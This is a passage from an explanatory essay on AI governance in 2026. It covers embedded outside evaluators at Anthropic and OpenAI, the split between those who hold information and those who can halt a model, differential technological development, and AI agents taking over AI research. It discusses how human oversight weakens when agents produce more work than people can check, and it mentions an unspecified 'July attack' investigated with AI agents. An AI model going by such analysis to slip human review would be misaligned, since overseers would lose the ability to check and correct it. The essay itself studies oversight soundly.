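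Outside evaluators used to work on much weaker terms. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report (METR, 2026). Since October, six METR employees have had offices, computers and internal access at Anthropic roughly like those of its own risk assessors, although customer data, legally privileged material and model design remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels still need its permission to publish.

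OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may speak to, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes. Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the arrangement much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but is glad the arrangement exists at all, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

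Both companies choose who examines them. Anthropic also pays one of its evaluators, Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators objected to such commercial ties. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Nothing comparable exists for AI, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

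### Who knows, who can stop it, and who answers for it

Oversight requires someone with the information that would reveal a danger, someone with the authority to stop the work, and someone who answers for the decision, and at present these are mostly different people.

| | Information | Authority to stop | Answerable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A great deal, within agreed limits | None | Honest reporting |
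| Directors and executives | Whatever their staff pass on | Full | The decision itself |
| California and New York officials | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No express power to halt training | Enforcing disclosure |
| European Commission | Documents and its own tests | Over sale in Europe | Enforcing the AI Act |
| US Commerce Secretary, if the FRONTIER Act passes | Audits and incident reports | Emergency suspension | Using that power properly |

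Rodriguez says that Astra's testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The testers had the information but no authority, while the executives had the authority and a large financial reason to go ahead. On List's account of responsibility, we can't blame an evaluator for a release she had no power to prevent, but we can blame a director who could have prevented it, even if he never read her report, because he had reasonable access to its contents.

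Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Legislators could increase that influence by requiring a named executive to receive the evaluators' full report and sign a statement that the model is safe enough to use. A regulator could receive the same report and have two or three weeks to object. Directors would still make the decision, but they couldn't later claim that they hadn't been told about the findings.

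### Choosing what to build first

Governments can also influence which technologies arrive first, even if they can't control how fast the whole field moves. In 2002, Bostrom proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, an approach he called differential technological development. Drago applies the idea to computer security, where he sees no reason in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defence.

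Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in 2023. He shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants people to favour the kinds that make defence easier without giving one authority control over everyone. His examples include better vaccines, air filters that stop infections from spreading indoors, and software that is hard to hack. He thinks defence may not be enough, and in 2025 he suggested that industrial AI chips should run only if several international bodies approved them every week, so that the world could cut its available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

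Many technologies help both attackers and defenders, which complicates the idea. A program that finds flaws in software will help whoever runs it, so its effect depends largely on who gets it first. If hospitals and banks have it six months before everyone else, they can repair flaws before attackers find them. A developer can therefore steer a technology's effects by choosing who gets it first, without changing what it builds.

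Economists have a model of how such steering could work. In "The Environment and Directed Technical Change" (2012), Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues describe an economy that can use clean or dirty technology. Researchers go wherever inventions earn more. If clean technology is a fraction r as productive as dirty technology, and the same effort brings equal progress in either, then the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly

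r^((1 − α)(ε − 1)),

where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of machines, and ε measures how easily buyers can substitute one technology for the other. (This leaves out a small correction for progress made during the period.)

With α at one-third and ε at 3, the exponent is 4/3. If clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns 40% as much, so nearly all researchers work on dirty technology and the gap widens. A government would have to multiply the profits of clean research by about 2.5 to make it equally attractive, or by more than six if it waited until clean technology was only a quarter as productive. Once clean technology has overtaken dirty technology, researchers prefer it without any subsidy. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that temporary support can redirect research permanently, and that delay makes the support more expensive.

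There is good evidence that the incentives matter. In a 2016 study of car industry patents, Philippe Aghion and four colleagues found that when companies faced 10% higher fuel prices, they took out about 10% more patents on clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid engines, and fewer on combustion engines. Companies that had taken out more clean patents in the past also went on to produce more of them, as the model predicts.

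AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them may be substitutes, as clean and dirty engines are. If so, early support for AI that assists workers would be most effective. But governments can tax fuel, and an inspector can tell an electric motor from a diesel engine. It is much harder to tell whether a language model assists or replaces the person using it.

Safety and capability may instead be complements. If buyers need both, ε is below 1 and the exponent is negative, so researchers earn more by working on whichever lags behind. When people can freely sell or use unsafe models, capability partly substitutes for safety. A licensing rule that keeps unsafe models off the market makes companies need both, so it would direct research towards safety without a subsidy.

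### When AI does the research

All of these policies assume that people still decide what AI companies do, but developers' own figures suggest that people do less of the work than before. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's claim that its agents put in about three days of work for every day its human researchers put in.

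There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and people supervised the work that Claude led. A person still had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security (September 2026). A day of an agent's work may also be work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

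Automating even a large share of the work speeds up research less than people might expect. If people still do tasks that take three-quarters of a project's time, a machine that finished the rest instantly would make the project only a third faster. If people's share fell to a tenth, the project could go ten times as fast. As automation spreads, human judgement becomes the main constraint on a project's speed, and a company in a race has a growing incentive to remove it.

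Supervision also gets harder because AI agents can produce more work than people have time to check. If a person needs two hours to check one agent-day of work properly, checking three agent-days of work per human day takes six hours. Checking ten would take twenty, so people would have to check a sample or let other AI systems do it. METR and Redwood Research had to rely on AI agents when they investigated the July attack, and they admitted that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones reports.

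So human agency shrinks, but unevenly. Executives can still decide how many chips a project gets and switch it off. But they understand less and less about what they are approving, and their authority is of limited use if they can't tell when to use it.

This makes Land's argument about shrinking decision time more pressing. Amodei has a similar worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive.

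If a technology's harms become clear two years after its release and it becomes very hard to change after seven, legislators have five years to act. If both happen twice as fast, the harms become clear after one year and the technology becomes very hard to change after three and a half, which leaves two and a half years. A legislature that takes three years to pass a law would no longer be able to act in time.

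People can change every number in this example. Evaluators inside the companies can reveal harms before release. Legislators can give a regulator standing powers, like the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, so that it can act within days. Pacing lengthens the whole period. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they could correct later. A hospital, for example, might keep enough trained staff to work without its AI system. None of these measures requires a parliament to debate each new model, which Land is right to say it couldn't do in time.

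Standing powers don't remove Collingridge's difficulty. Legislators have to write them before they know the dangers, so they will get some details wrong and should expect to revise them often. According to Keith, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia made this point against a proposal to stop states from passing AI laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

### Objections to steering

Many critics fear that steering would concentrate power. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* echoes Le Pogam's worry that regulation would shut out newcomers. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that every company that signed the White House accord of September already had the controls it calls for. If Congress made those controls compulsory, the signatories would already comply, while newcomers would have to pay to catch up. Lawmakers can limit this disadvantage by exempting small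 developers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, sets duties that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A government that can stop any model could also favour its friends or keep the best systems for itself, which worries people who trust officials even less than companies. But American officials already held up several models in 2026 under rules that few people could see. A statute could require officials to publish their reasons, allow developers to appeal to a court, and cause each order to expire unless officials renewed it. These safeguards can fail, but they would still leave officials with less arbitrary power than they had that summer.

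Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Even if advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay would, in expectation, save more people now alive than it let die if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. On these grounds, someone who thinks a year of safety research could reduce that risk from 10% to 8% should accept the delay, while someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should reject it. During the delay, people would still have today's models, which, as Rodriguez says, nobody has come close to using fully.

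The remaining worry is that careful countries would fall behind careless ones. Mint sees little hope of sustaining a pause while the United States and China are both so afraid of losing the lead. A country can protect itself by making its limits conditional on the other side's, much as arms control treaties let a party withdraw. The companies' safety policies contain similar conditions, but each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct excuses its own. A public body with access to inspectors' reports would have less to gain from excusing the company.

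Governments with large markets also have some influence over careless developers. The EU AI Act applies to any company that sells models in Europe, wherever it trains them, so a developer that ignores the rules risks losing its European customers. A military project doesn't need customers, and other countries could restrain it only through an agreement they could verify.
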